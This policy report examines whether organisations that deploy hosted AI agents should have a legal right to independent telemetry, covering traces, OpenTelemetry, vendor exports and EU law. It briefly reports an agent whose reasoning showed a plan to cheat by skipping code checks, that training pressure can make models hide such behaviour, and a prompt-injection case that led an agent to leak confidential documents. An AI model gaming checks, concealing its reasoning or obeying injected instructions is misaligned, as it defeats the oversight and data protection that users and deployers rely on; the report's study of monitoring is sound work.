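# Should deployers of AI agents have a right to independent telemetry on them?

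## What an agent's telemetry records and who holds it

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, through software tools, to complete a task. A system that reads a shop's returns policy, looks up a customer's order and sends the refund is an agent, but a chatbot that only recites the policy is not. Many organisations that use agents subscribe to one that another company, the vendor, built and runs on its own computers. As the agent works, the vendor's software emits data, called telemetry, about what the agent is doing, such as which model ran, which tools it used and how long each step took.

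The vendor usually decides how much of an agent's telemetry the customer sees. The policy question is whether the law should instead entitle the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority, to have the record and show it to monitors of its choosing. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design AI agents, unlike human agents, to keep detailed records of their own activity automatically, but that visibility into AI agents remains limited.

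### One refund, step by step

A run starts when a person gives the agent an instruction. The instruction goes first to a layer of ordinary program code, which Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, call scaffolding. The scaffolding combines the instruction with the developer's standing instructions, sends the text to the model and reads the model's output. If the output is a request to use a tool, the scaffolding passes the request on, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a request. The model works only from this text and what it learned in training.

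A hypothetical retailer rents a customer-service agent from a vendor. The vendor runs the agent platform and keeps a searchable copy of the retailer's policy documents on it. A second company hosts the model, a payment company owns the refund tool, and the retailer keeps the order database on its own network. On 1 March the retailer cut its returns window from 60 days to 30, but the old policy is still in the vendor's search index. On 14 June a customer asks to return headphones that arrived 45 days earlier.

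| Time | Step | What a full record holds |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | Customer's message | Request to return headphones, with the order number |
| 10:02:02 | Tool call: order lookup | Input: order number. Result: delivered 30 April, price £129 |
| 10:02:03 | Retrieval: policy search | Query: returns window. Top result: the old policy, 60 days |
| 10:02:05 | Model call | Input: everything above. Reasoning: 45 days is within 60, so a refund is due |
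| 10:02:07 | Tool call: refund | Input: order number, £129. Result: success |
| 10:02:08 | Final answer | Confirmation that £129 is on its way |

(The model also ran briefly before the other steps, to choose them. The table keeps only the call that decided the matter.)

The whole record is an orchestration trace, which lists the steps of one agent run in order and shows which step, model or sub-agent led to which. A sub-agent is another agent that takes on part of the task. The order lookup and the refund are tool calls, requests by the agent to outside software, each with its inputs and result. The old policy is retrieved context, material that the software fetched during the run and gave to the model before it decided. The line about 45 days being within 60 comes from the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Vendors may show, summarise or hide that text.

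If the retailer has only the agent's final answer, it learns that the agent promised a customer £129. The message looks like a correct refund, so the retailer would have to check the delivery date to notice the mistake. It also could not be sure that the money had moved.

With the tool calls, the retailer can learn much more. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which deals with security incidents involving agents, lists four ways tool use can cause one: the tool malfunctions, or the agent picks the wrong tool, gives it the wrong inputs or uses tools in the wrong order. Investigators have to be able to tell these apart to understand an incident. Here the retailer can use the tool calls to rule out all four, since both tools worked, the order number and the amount were right, and the lookup came before the payment. It can see that the refund broke its 30-day rule and that the fault lay in the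 agent's decision, but not why the agent made that decision. The model may have misread the current policy, the customer may have talked it into an exception, or somebody may have planted an instruction in a document the agent read (a "prompt injection").

The full trace fills that gap by showing that the model correctly applied an outdated document. Deleting that file fixes the problem without changing the model or its instructions. The trace also helps establish who should pay. If the retailer never withdrew the old policy, it is responsible for the loss. If it did, but the vendor's index kept serving a stale copy, the vendor bears some responsibility. Settling this would also require a history of uploads and deletions, but the trace narrows a dispute over three and a half months of wrong refunds to the history of one file.

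Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents into system factors, which lie in how the developer trained and built the agent; contextual factors, which lie in its surroundings and inputs; and cognitive errors, which lie in how it handled them. The stale policy is a contextual factor, while a misreading of the current one would have been a cognitive error. They give the example of a support agent that normally checks a customer's order history but gives generic advice whenever a cap on requests blocks the lookup. A manager who reads only the answers can see that some are vague but not why.

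The reasoning trace adds little to the refund case, since anyone with the old policy and the delivery date can work out what happened. It can matter much more in other cases. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. They also cite a finding from the same research that strong training pressure against such reasoning can lead models to hide the behaviour. The reasoning trace is therefore weaker evidence than a tool call, because it is text about the agent's actions rather than an action itself.

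### OpenTelemetry and its purpose

Companies that exchange telemetry need a common format, and the leading candidate for agents is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for producing and transporting telemetry. It merged two earlier projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, both of which tried to give programmers one way to record what their software does and send the data elsewhere. OpenTelemetry deliberately leaves storage and display to other products.

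The basic unit is the span, a record of one piece of work. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* explains that each span has a name, a start and end time, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that gave rise to it. Spans with the same trace identifier make up a trace, and the parent links arrange them as a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes an agent's tree as having one span for the run at the top and a span beneath it for each model call and tool call. The vocabulary has a separate span for retrieval, so the refund run fits the format well.

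OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines a log as a timestamped message that is not necessarily tied to any particular request. The retailer's order database might log that somebody read an order at 10:02:02, but not why. Tracing passes a trace identifier along with each request, so that engineers can later join spans from different companies' machines. If the vendor's platform attaches its identifier to the order lookup, the retailer can use it to match its own database record to the vendor's trace. Otherwise, the retailer has to match them by timestamp.

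Engineers designed this telemetry to keep software running. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* (2025) lists monitoring and troubleshooting as typical uses, and says that agent developers also feed telemetry into tools that score the agent's work. An agent can go badly wrong while every measure of technical health looks normal. In Microsoft's example, an email agent asks a research agent for information, the research agent fetches a web page containing hidden instructions, and the email agent then forwards confidential documents to outsiders. No request fails and no alarm goes off. The refund run's record looks healthy too, with a duration of eight seconds and no errors.

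The standard's defaults reflect that purpose. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that recording software leave out the model's instructions, inputs and outputs unless someone switches them on, because they are often bulky and sensitive. The inputs and results of tool calls are optional too. A default trace of the refund would show that a tool called "refund" ran for about a second and succeeded, but not the amount, the delivery date or the policy. Switching on the optional list of retrieved documents might not show which version of the returns policy the agent retrieved, because the conventions call for only an identifier and a relevance score for each document, and the vendor might store both versions under one identifier. Microsoft advises development teams to log much more: the prompts and responses, where each retrieved item came from, the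 inputs to each tool and the permissions in force.

Sampling means keeping only some traces to save money. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* says that in high-volume systems, a sample of 1% or less commonly represents the rest very accurately. That is enough to measure average speed, but it is close to useless for investigating one disputed refund, because a 1% sample omits any given run 99 times in 100. Keeping every trace that contains an error would not help, because the refund run contained none. The same page does warn against sampling where regulation forbids dropping data.

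Some contributors have tried to extend OpenTelemetry to cover records that an auditor could rely on. In October 2024, a contributor under the username mlenkeit (2024) proposed a working group on audit logging, meaning records that software companies must keep for long periods and guarantee to be complete. OpenTelemetry's rules forbid its programming interface from interrupting an application with an error, but one reviewer thought that an audit log might have to do so when it receives invalid data. A year later, the project's governance committee replied that audit logging was within the project's scope but that it had no resources for a new group, and suggested that the proposers continue separately. A law requiring vendors to export "OpenTelemetry data" would therefore guarantee the format but not a complete record. The format is also still changing. TrueFoundry (2026), a vendor in this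 market, found that the vocabulary for generative AI still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August 2026.

### Who can record which step

In the refund example, the platform can record everything because its scaffolding handles every message. The model's host sees nearly as much, including the text of the old policy and the results of both tool calls, but it sees only what the scaffolding sends and can't observe the tools running. The payment company sees the refund request and its outcome. The retailer's own network carries only the order lookup, because the policy search ran inside the vendor's platform and the refund request went straight from the platform to the payment company. The retailer can therefore record the order lookup itself and find the payment in its account with the payment company, but it depends on the vendor for a record of the policy retrieval, which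 is the step that explains the mistake.

A different design would change who holds these records. OpenTelemetry distinguishes tools that run on the agent's side from tools for which the agent only writes the inputs and the customer's software does the work. If the vendor had set up the refund the second way, the retailer would have had its own record of the request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also distinguishes remote agent services from agents that run inside the caller's own program. A retailer that ran the agent in its own program could also record the retrieval, and would depend on outsiders only for records of what happened inside the model host and the payment company.

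The platform's record can also have gaps when an agent delegates work. If the vendor's agent hands part of a job to another firm's agent, no single company holds the full trace unless the others pass their parts back. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that the cause of a failure may lie with the agent that delegated, the agent that took over, the data the second agent received or the communication between them.

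One of OpenTelemetry's founding principles is "You own the data that you generate." For a company that monitors its own software, this is meant to prevent dependence on any one supplier. With a hosted agent, the vendor owns the software that generates most of the data, so the principle, read literally, favours the vendor.

### Two meanings of "deployer"

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) write in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the deployer generally has access to all of an agent's outputs, while a tool's provider knows only those that concern its own service. They use "deployer" for whoever runs the system and offers it to users as a service, such as Microsoft when it deploys OpenAI's models in its own products. In a hosted arrangement the deployer is the vendor, so in the refund example the vendor would generally have this access, rather than the retailer.

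The EU AI Act instead uses "deployer" for the vendor's customer. Its *Article 3* defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. A "provider" is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Yesiltuna (2026) notes that the term "deployer" was almost new to EU law, and compares it with an earlier definition that called much the same party the "user". This report uses the Act's meaning from here on, so the retailer is the deployer. The difference matters in practice because a recommendation that "deployers should keep activity logs" puts the duty on the customer in the Act's usage, but on the vendor in the other usage.

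### Three senses of "independent"

People who call for "independent telemetry" may want any of three arrangements, and a vendor could grant one while refusing the others.

Independent access means that the deployer receives a copy of the vendor's record in its own storage. Some vendors already sell this. Relevance AI's *Stream AI audit logs and execution traces with OpenTelemetry* describes a feed to a "customer-owned destination". The retailer could then search the record without asking permission and keep it after the contract ends. But the vendor's software still writes the record, so if it leaves out the policy search, the search will be missing from the retailer's copy too.

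Independent capture means that software outside the vendor's control makes the record. The retailer might require every refund request to pass through a checkpoint on its own network, which would record the order number and amount regardless of what the vendor chose to log. This guards against omission as well as later editing, while a tamper-evident log, which lets others detect changes to its entries, guards only against editing. However, the checkpoint records only traffic that crosses it, so it would miss the search that turned up the old policy, which happened entirely on the vendor's platform.

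Independent review means that someone other than the vendor reads and judges the record. The reader could be a third-party monitor, an outside firm or body that works for the deployer, a regulator or the public. Review requires neither of the other two. An assessor in the vendor's office could read the full trace and find the stale policy without the retailer ever holding a copy.

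## What customers can see of commercial agents today

How much of this record a customer can get depends heavily on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. All are general-purpose products that work with little setup: 12 chat applications, five agents that operate a web browser or a device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce. The index records 45 items of information about each, including what a user can monitor.

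Ten of the 30 agents came with detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning. Six showed a summary of the reasoning without a detailed record of tool calls. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a request limit. These groups may overlap, because an agent can offer a trace without a usage meter. In the refund example, a summary might accurately read "checked the returns policy", but the retailer still wouldn't know which version the agent had checked.

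Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether many of the business platforms let anyone monitor individual runs. This is probably their most important finding for deployers, because companies often leave these agents to work unattended. On six of the platforms, an event such as a new email can trigger an agent, which then finishes the task with no person involved, so anyone who later wants to know what it did needs a record. Most customers would also struggle to add recording themselves, since 23 of the 30 products are fully closed source.

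The Index is based on documentation, websites, published papers and, where possible, trying demos, but not on experiments. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The Index is therefore good evidence of what a customer could find out before signing a contract. It is weaker evidence of what paying customers receive, because a vendor may provide traces that it does not advertise, or advertise traces that have gaps. A trace on the vendor's screen is also less useful to a deployer than a copy in its own storage.

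### Exports from Anthropic and Salesforce

Some vendors have since made such copies easier to get. In *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a public beta of tracing on 14 October. It covers direct requests to Claude and also Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting customers' agents. The customer names a destination, and the platform sends it a trace of every turn, model call and tool use, with timings, identifiers and the amount of text processed. Earlier options were less complete. For example, software from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, traced a managed agent's main session but not all the work of its sub-agents.

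The export leaves out prompts and responses by default, as OpenTelemetry recommends. Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026), a guide for web agencies, reports that the default setting is "Metadata only" and that the customer must turn on "Full content" to include them. Anthropic's pricing page listed no charge for the feature as of 15 October, although the company that stores the traces may charge for them. The customer chooses where the copy is stored, so it can also set how long to keep it.

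How a customer reaches Claude also affects what the customer can record. Digital Matters describes two kinds of tracing. One runs on Anthropic's platform and covers tools that Anthropic operates, such as web search. The other runs in the customer's code and misses those tools. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry can use only the second kind, so they would not get a record of a search that ran on the server.

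A more basic limit for deployers is that these traces go to whoever holds the Anthropic account. If the refund agent ran on Claude, the account holder would be the platform vendor, and the retailer would receive the traces only if the vendor passed them on. Many deployers are probably in this position, because most agents in the AI Agent Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, often supplied by a different company. The index's *Further Details* concludes that no single entity in these chains bears clear responsibility.

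Vendors can separate one customer's records from another's. By default, telemetry from the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, identifies only the service that calls Claude. Anthropic tells developers who serve many users to label each run with the user and the customer organisation. A vendor that does this could send each customer its own traces, and some agent platforms already sell such feeds.

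Other Anthropic products have different defaults. In Claude Code, a coding agent that usually runs on a developer's own machine, tracing is off until someone enables it. Once it is on, the trace still omits prompt text, the details of tool inputs and the content that tools return, unless the customer changes three more settings. Even with those changed, it doesn't include the output of a tool call that ended in an error, or the content of a PDF or image that the agent opened. If the retailer's old policy had been a PDF, a standard Claude Code trace would show that the agent read a file, but not that the file gave customers 60 days.

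A more detailed mode adds the model's output and more of its instructions. Anthropic recommends it only for debugging and warns against using it in production. For interactive sessions in the command-line version, the customer's organisation must also be on an approved list. A customer may therefore need the vendor's permission to get the fullest trace, even on its own machines.

Claude's add-ins for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook send much more by default. Once an administrator names a destination, Anthropic sends it the user's prompts, the inputs and outputs of tools, and the addresses of documents. In the standard setups, the export leaves out Claude's replies, any multiple-choice questions Claude asked the user, and the user's answers. It also replaces the names of tools from outside connectors with a generic label. It cuts each prompt, input or output at 4,000 characters, about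 650 words, unless the customer raises the limit, to at most 32,000. The default limit could easily cut off a returns window stated on the third page of a long policy. The export is available to organisations on the Claude Enterprise plan and to those that connect through a cloud provider or their own gateway, so some customers would need a more expensive plan to get it.

Salesforce's Agentforce is closer to the refund agent, since many companies use it for customer service. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes an export in OpenTelemetry format that contains turns, messages, model calls, actions, quality scores and user feedback. The customer must first switch on data collection. It can then request one session at a time, and only if the session began within the previous 72 hours.

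That window is short for anyone investigating a complaint. A retailer that noticed a wrong refund a week later could not fetch the trace this way. It would need a program that had been collecting every session as it happened, and Salesforce suggests building one. The underlying data is stored in Data 360, Salesforce's data platform, and the customer may still be able to query it there after the window closes. The export requires Data 360, and the guide gives no price for either.

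Reasoning text is harder to obtain than the other parts of a trace. Ten of the agents in the Index displayed it, but it does not appear in Salesforce's list of exported items or in Anthropic's description of its Office export. A customer might be able to read an agent's reasoning on screen but have no copy to search or to show a third-party monitor.

### What five coding agents sent in a test

The evidence so far comes from vendors' descriptions of their own products and from guides based on them. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) reports a direct measurement. Over six sessions, Kovrr ran five agents on an identical task and captured everything they sent to an OpenTelemetry collector, a program that receives telemetry. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and GitHub's Copilot CLI.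 CLI stands for command-line interface, where the user types instructions.

Kovrr found that telemetry is useful but insufficient. It has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells risk products, including one that combines agents' telemetry with other records. Customers can check most of the specific results fairly easily.

Four of the five agents recorded both the command they ran on the computer and its output. This is valuable because a company's other security tools would mostly show an encrypted connection to a model, or one program starting another, which developers' tools do all day. All but Copilot CLI recorded decisions to approve an action. Gemini CLI recorded the most detail about approvals, distinguishing those a person gave from those the software granted automatically.

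Even when telemetry is free to export, it can be expensive to store because the records can be large. Codex produced 2.7 megabytes for a four-step task, so a company with 10,000 such runs a day would collect about 27 gigabytes daily. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts OpenTelemetry, describes the output of coding agents in *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) as a "wall of text" that is expensive to store and hard to make sense of.

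The agents also used different channels. OpenTelemetry carries traces, logs and metrics, and Kovrr found that several agents put the material most relevant to security in logs, while many companies collect only traces. A developer's account from October, Tech Adventures in Business Central's *"Dev X used 200k tokens with Opus" is not telemetry* (2026), describes a setup in which Claude Code sent metrics and logged events, while GitHub Copilot sent traces and metrics. A company that used both and collected only traces would have received no telemetry from Claude Code.

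None of the five could show what a command had changed. Codex recorded the command and everything it printed, but Kovrr points out that the agent's software does not decide whether a login had permission or whether a file was really deleted. Other systems hold that information. Likewise, "success" in the refund run is only what the refund tool reported. Kovrr's argument rests on how such systems work rather than on the test results, so it would hold whatever Kovrr sold.

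Two products did not behave as their documentation described. GitHub's documentation indicated that Copilot CLI would turn off its export rather than send data unencrypted. In the test, it sent 407 unencrypted kilobytes, including the text of prompts, without logging a warning. Claude Cowork was supposed to include prompts by default, but under the same administrator settings, one version of the app included them and another removed them. Anthropic now tells customers that Cowork sends full prompts when their content settings cover them. Because an export can expose more or record less than its documentation indicates, documentation alone is a weak basis for judging any of these exports, and so is the Index, which relied on documentation.

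Customers can also easily miss a failure in the telemetry feed. Each of the five agents took its telemetry settings from the developer's machine, and Kovrr notes that an agent with telemetry switched off looks the same as one that nobody used that week. Anthropic acknowledges that when its Agent SDK can't reach the telemetry destination, the agent keeps working and the software discards the data, by default without an error message. Administrators can now set telemetry centrally for Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, which should help, though Kovrr did not test this.

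The test was also limited because it used one task and no agent was trying to avoid being recorded. It covered coding agents, which mostly run on machines the customer controls, so the results may be more favourable than they would be for an agent on a vendor's servers. Anthropic has started to narrow that difference for its own hosted service. In *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026), it announced a private beta on 12 November that lets companies run managed agents in their own cloud or on their own premises.

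### The state of the shared vocabulary

A third-party monitor that works for several deployers needs records it can compare. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation gave OpenTelemetry as a whole "graduated" status, the mark of an established project, on 21 May 2026. OpenTelemetry's vocabulary for AI is much less settled. It still had no official release in August, and Kovrr had counted 614 sets of changes to it by then, 80 of them in the preceding 60 days.

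The five agents used standard AI names very unevenly, for between 5% and 100% of the data fields in their traces. One agent, for example, used the standard name for the amount of text it had read, while another used a name of its own. An automated check written for the standard name would find nothing in the second agent's records and give no error, so whoever was monitoring the agent might conclude there was nothing to find.

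Some useful facts have no standard name. Kovrr checked all 67 fields in the vocabulary for AI models and their tool connections and found none for a person's approval or consent. The four agents that recorded approvals used their own names for them, so a company that kept only the standard fields would lose the approvals. A proposal to add terms for agents' tasks, teams and memory has been open since August 2025, but when Kovrr looked, nobody had linked any draft changes to it.

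Anthropic's October export does follow the vocabulary, which should make Claude's traces easier to combine with others. But Digital Matters reports that Anthropic has warned the names may still change during the beta, and says customers may have to rework the dashboards they build now. For now, a monitor would have to write and maintain a separate translation for many of the products it covers.

The table shows what each product sends. The last row comes from Kovrr's test, and the other rows come from vendors' descriptions or guides based on those descriptions.

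| Product | Sequence of steps | Tool inputs and results | Retrieved context | Prompts and replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents and direct requests to Claude | Yes, once the customer names a destination | Tool use by default; content only with "Full content" on | Only as part of prompts, with "Full content" on | Only with "Full content" on |
| Claude Code | Yes, but tracing is off by default | Off by default; no output from failed calls | Text files if switched on; no PDFs or images | Prompts if switched on; replies in traces only in debugging mode |
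| Claude for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook | Yes, once an administrator names a destination | Yes, cut at 4,000 characters by default | Within tool results, with the same cut | Prompts yes; replies no in standard setups |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Yes, once data collection is on; sessions from the last 72 hours | Actions | Not listed separately | Messages and model calls |
| Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI | Varies; some material is in logs | Commands and output from at least two of the three | Not reported | Copilot sent prompts; not reported for the others |

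## What existing law gives deployers

Vendors offer the exports described so far by commercial choice, and they could withdraw them or put them behind a more expensive plan. The EU AI Act regulates the logs of AI systems directly, but its logging rules cover only the systems it classes as high-risk, and none of those rules applies before December 2027. Two other EU laws, one for financial firms' technology suppliers and one for connected products and cloud services, come closer to giving some customers a right of access.

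### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act places the basic logging duty on the vendor. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events that help people spot risks and major modifications, help the vendor monitor its product after sale, and help deployers monitor the system in use. The article lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. It does not mention tool calls, retrieved context or reasoning. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability and leaves the design to the vendor.

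The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the vendor's instructions for use to describe, "where relevant", the mechanisms that allow deployers to "properly collect, store and interpret the logs".

The Act divides the duty to store logs between vendors and deployers. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that vendors must keep logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same duty for deployers, with the same limit. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

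Article 26(5) also requires deployers to monitor how the system operates "on the basis of the instructions for use". A deployer with reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must stop using it and tell the vendor or distributor and the authorities. The deployer must also report a serious incident immediately. Despite these duties, the Act never explicitly requires the vendor to show the deployer the logs.

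### Whether these duties add up to a right

The argument for a right starts from the purpose of the rules, which EU courts give weight to when they interpret legislation. Article 12 lists monitoring by deployers as one of the reasons for logging, and deployers cannot monitor a system using logs they cannot see. Article 13(1) requires systems to be transparent enough for both vendors and deployers to meet their obligations. The duty to describe mechanisms for collecting logs makes little sense unless legislators expected those mechanisms to exist. On this reading, a vendor that hosts a recruitment agent and shows employers only its final rankings is selling a system that breaks the law.

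The wording mostly suggests that vendors don't have to give deployers access to logs. Article 13(3)(f) requires only a description, so a vendor that offers no mechanism can reply that it has nothing to describe. The proviso about control suggests that legislators expected some logs to be out of the deployer's reach. They limited what the deployer must keep but did not require the vendor to hand anything over.

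Where legislators wanted someone to have access, they said so in the Act. Article 21(2), reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, requires a vendor to open its logs to an authority that makes a reasoned request, but the article does not mention deployers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, spelled out the "technical access" that companies in the supply chain owe to whichever company counts as the provider, but left Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26 unchanged.

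The case against a right to the vendor's full record seems stronger than the case for it. The case for a narrower right is more convincing, because a vendor probably can't leave a deployer with no usable information about the running system. The deployer then couldn't do the monitoring that the Act requires. But a dashboard of alerts and error rates might be enough for that monitoring, and such a dashboard would have shown nothing wrong with the refund run.

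Practitioners appear to read the storage duties as shared, with each side keeping the logs it controls. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, describes the obligation this way. *EU AI Act compliance*, a set of terms from Unless, a company that hosts AI services, puts a similar split into a contract. The customer must keep logs "where logs are under Customer's control", while Unless maintains the logging of interactions. The company also promises to supply, on reasonable request, the information and technical documentation that customers need for their own duties. Its example is model cards, which describe a model in general and don't record what it did on a particular day.

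The proviso about control also gives deployers an odd incentive not to switch on an export. Doing so gives them control of a copy, and probably a new duty to keep it for six months.

Regulators are in a much better position than deployers. National authorities can request logs. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces parts of the Act, can order companies to give access to their AI systems and to retain data, and it can appoint outside experts and auditors. The AI Office's powers mainly cover systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, so a vendor that builds on someone else's model would usually answer to a national authority. A deployer can complain to the AI Office about a system within its remit, but the office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act. A deployer that wanted the trace for a dispute over money would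 therefore probably not get it this way.

### What a compliant log might leave out

Even a deployer that won access might receive a record that explains little. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that if a log does not show what each entry means and how the entries relate, it may satisfy part of the recording duty but still fail to support human oversight, which Article 14 requires separately. For example, a list of six timestamps would record the refund run in some sense but would not show that the old policy led to the payment.

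*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that dividing a job among several agents also scatters the evidence for a decision. The duty to keep logs "under their control" does not require anyone to bring that evidence together.

In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) asks what a log would need to contain for someone to work out which step caused an outcome. Mahale simulated a four-step chain in which a retrieval fed a later tool call, and compared two methods of finding the responsible step. The methods disagreed on 52 of 60 runs. The first picked the tool call, which wrote the result, and the second picked the retrieval, which supplied the content. Mahale considers both answers defensible because the first method looks for the point at which the outcome became inevitable and the second looks for the step that made the difference. In the refund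 case, the equivalent choice is between the payment and the stale policy. The second method also needs a record of the random draws behind the agent's choices, which Article 12 does not mention. The simulation did not measure how often real logs fall short, but it suggests that vendors could take "traceability" to require quite different records.

### The refund agent, and the dates

None of these duties is likely to help the retailer, because a refund agent is probably not high-risk. A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is by being used in a field listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review mentions employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds biometrics, migration and access to essential services. Refunds for headphones do not fit any of these.

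The second route covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys, mainly where the AI is a safety component. The 2026 amendment narrows this route. A system used solely for non-safety purposes such as service efficiency, automation or convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, showed in July that the Commission still had to issue guidelines on classification, so some borderline cases remain open.

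The answer would change if the retailer used an agent to screen job applicants. If the vendor sold it for that purpose, all the duties above would apply. If the vendor sold it only for customer service and the retailer repurposed it, the retailer would become the provider under Article 25. It would then take on the vendor's duties, but could also claim information and technical access from the vendor. It would lose that claim if the vendor had clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

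The amendment also delayed the duties, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III fields and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

Some agents will be exempt for longer. If a vendor lawfully puts a type of system on the market before the relevant date, the duties do not apply to that type until its design changes significantly. This rule suits machines manufactured in identical units, but it is much less clear how it applies to a hosted agent whose vendor changes the instructions every week and replaces the underlying model twice a year. If vendors can argue that such changes are not significant, an agent launched in November 2027 could be exempt from the logging duties for years.

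Mahale identifies another timing gap. Article 86, which gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer, has applied since 2 August 2026. The logging duties that could supply evidence for an explanation start 16 months later. A bank that uses an agent to assess loans may therefore owe an applicant an explanation now, without a matching right to the vendor's logs. Article 86's effect in the meantime is debatable, since the amendment also postponed the section that defines which systems are high-risk.

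### Two draft standards on logging

Technical standards will probably decide what "logging" means in practice. A vendor that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers how AI systems should log events, and the draft European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to Article 12.

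*prEN 18229-1*, a draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), repeats the Act's aim by requiring logging that enables deployers to monitor the system's operation. It includes a clause on the events that would support this monitoring, but leaves the vendor to decide how much traceability suits the system's purpose. A note also defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough for "a competent authority or provider" to verify that the system worked as intended. The note doesn't mention deployers, which supports the narrower reading of the Act.

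The draft also ties logging to harm, which it defines as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it could lead to one of these. A wrong refund of £129 would probably not count as harm, so even a vendor that followed the standard voluntarily might have no reason to log the policy search.

The international draft fits agents better on the content of logs. The 2025 text of CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists possible sources of log information, including messages between a system and its components and the use of "stored or external data". That would cover the tool calls and the retrieval of the old policy. But the draft says only that logs *can* include these, and it tells organisations to choose which events to log according to risk. It also allows the logging software to sit outside the AI system, so a vendor could follow the standard and let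 a customer's own recorder do part of the logging.

The same draft has separate clauses on access for AI users, AI providers and third parties. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), by a German engineering association, explains that a governance scheme, an agreed set of rules for managing the system, determines who can read, write or delete logs. Third parties may have access only if they hold the necessary permissions and can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and eventual deletion. A third-party monitor would therefore depend on whoever sets the permissions, even if it met the other conditions. The standards are voluntary, and a vendor can comply with the Act in some other way.

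Neither standard is final. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the international standard had reached the final-draft stage. The European standard went out to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May, and CEN lists its publication date as 30 May 2027. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible for the AI Act standards, had agreed on special measures to have the key ones ready by the end of 2026. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, records that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. If the European logging standard appears in May 2027, vendors will have about six months to adopt it before the first duties apply.

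### Audit rights for financial firms

Banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms already have something much closer to the proposed right under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, which has applied since 17 January 2025. The Act aims to stop a failure at a technology supplier from disabling a financial firm, and Article 30 sets out what the contract between them must contain.

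The strongest terms apply when the service supports a "critical or important" function, roughly one whose disruption would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. The contract must then let the firm monitor the supplier's performance on an ongoing basis, with unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The firm can send a third party to act for it, its regulator has the same rights, and the supplier must cooperate with inspections. A hosted agent would normally count as a technology service under this law, so a bank that used one to approve payments could probably send its own auditor to examine the agent's traces.

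The right exists only through the contract, but a small bank has considerable leverage because it cannot lawfully buy the service for such a function without these terms. A vendor that refuses them loses the sale, and every other financial firm has to ask for the same terms.

The law was not written for agents and does not list the events a supplier must record. If the supplier never stored which version of a document its agent retrieved, the bank's auditor will not find that information. The law also does not require a continuous feed or a particular format, so the bank might have to view records at the supplier's office when it wanted a copy in its own storage. If an audit would affect the rights of the supplier's other customers, the bank and the supplier can agree on other forms of assurance.

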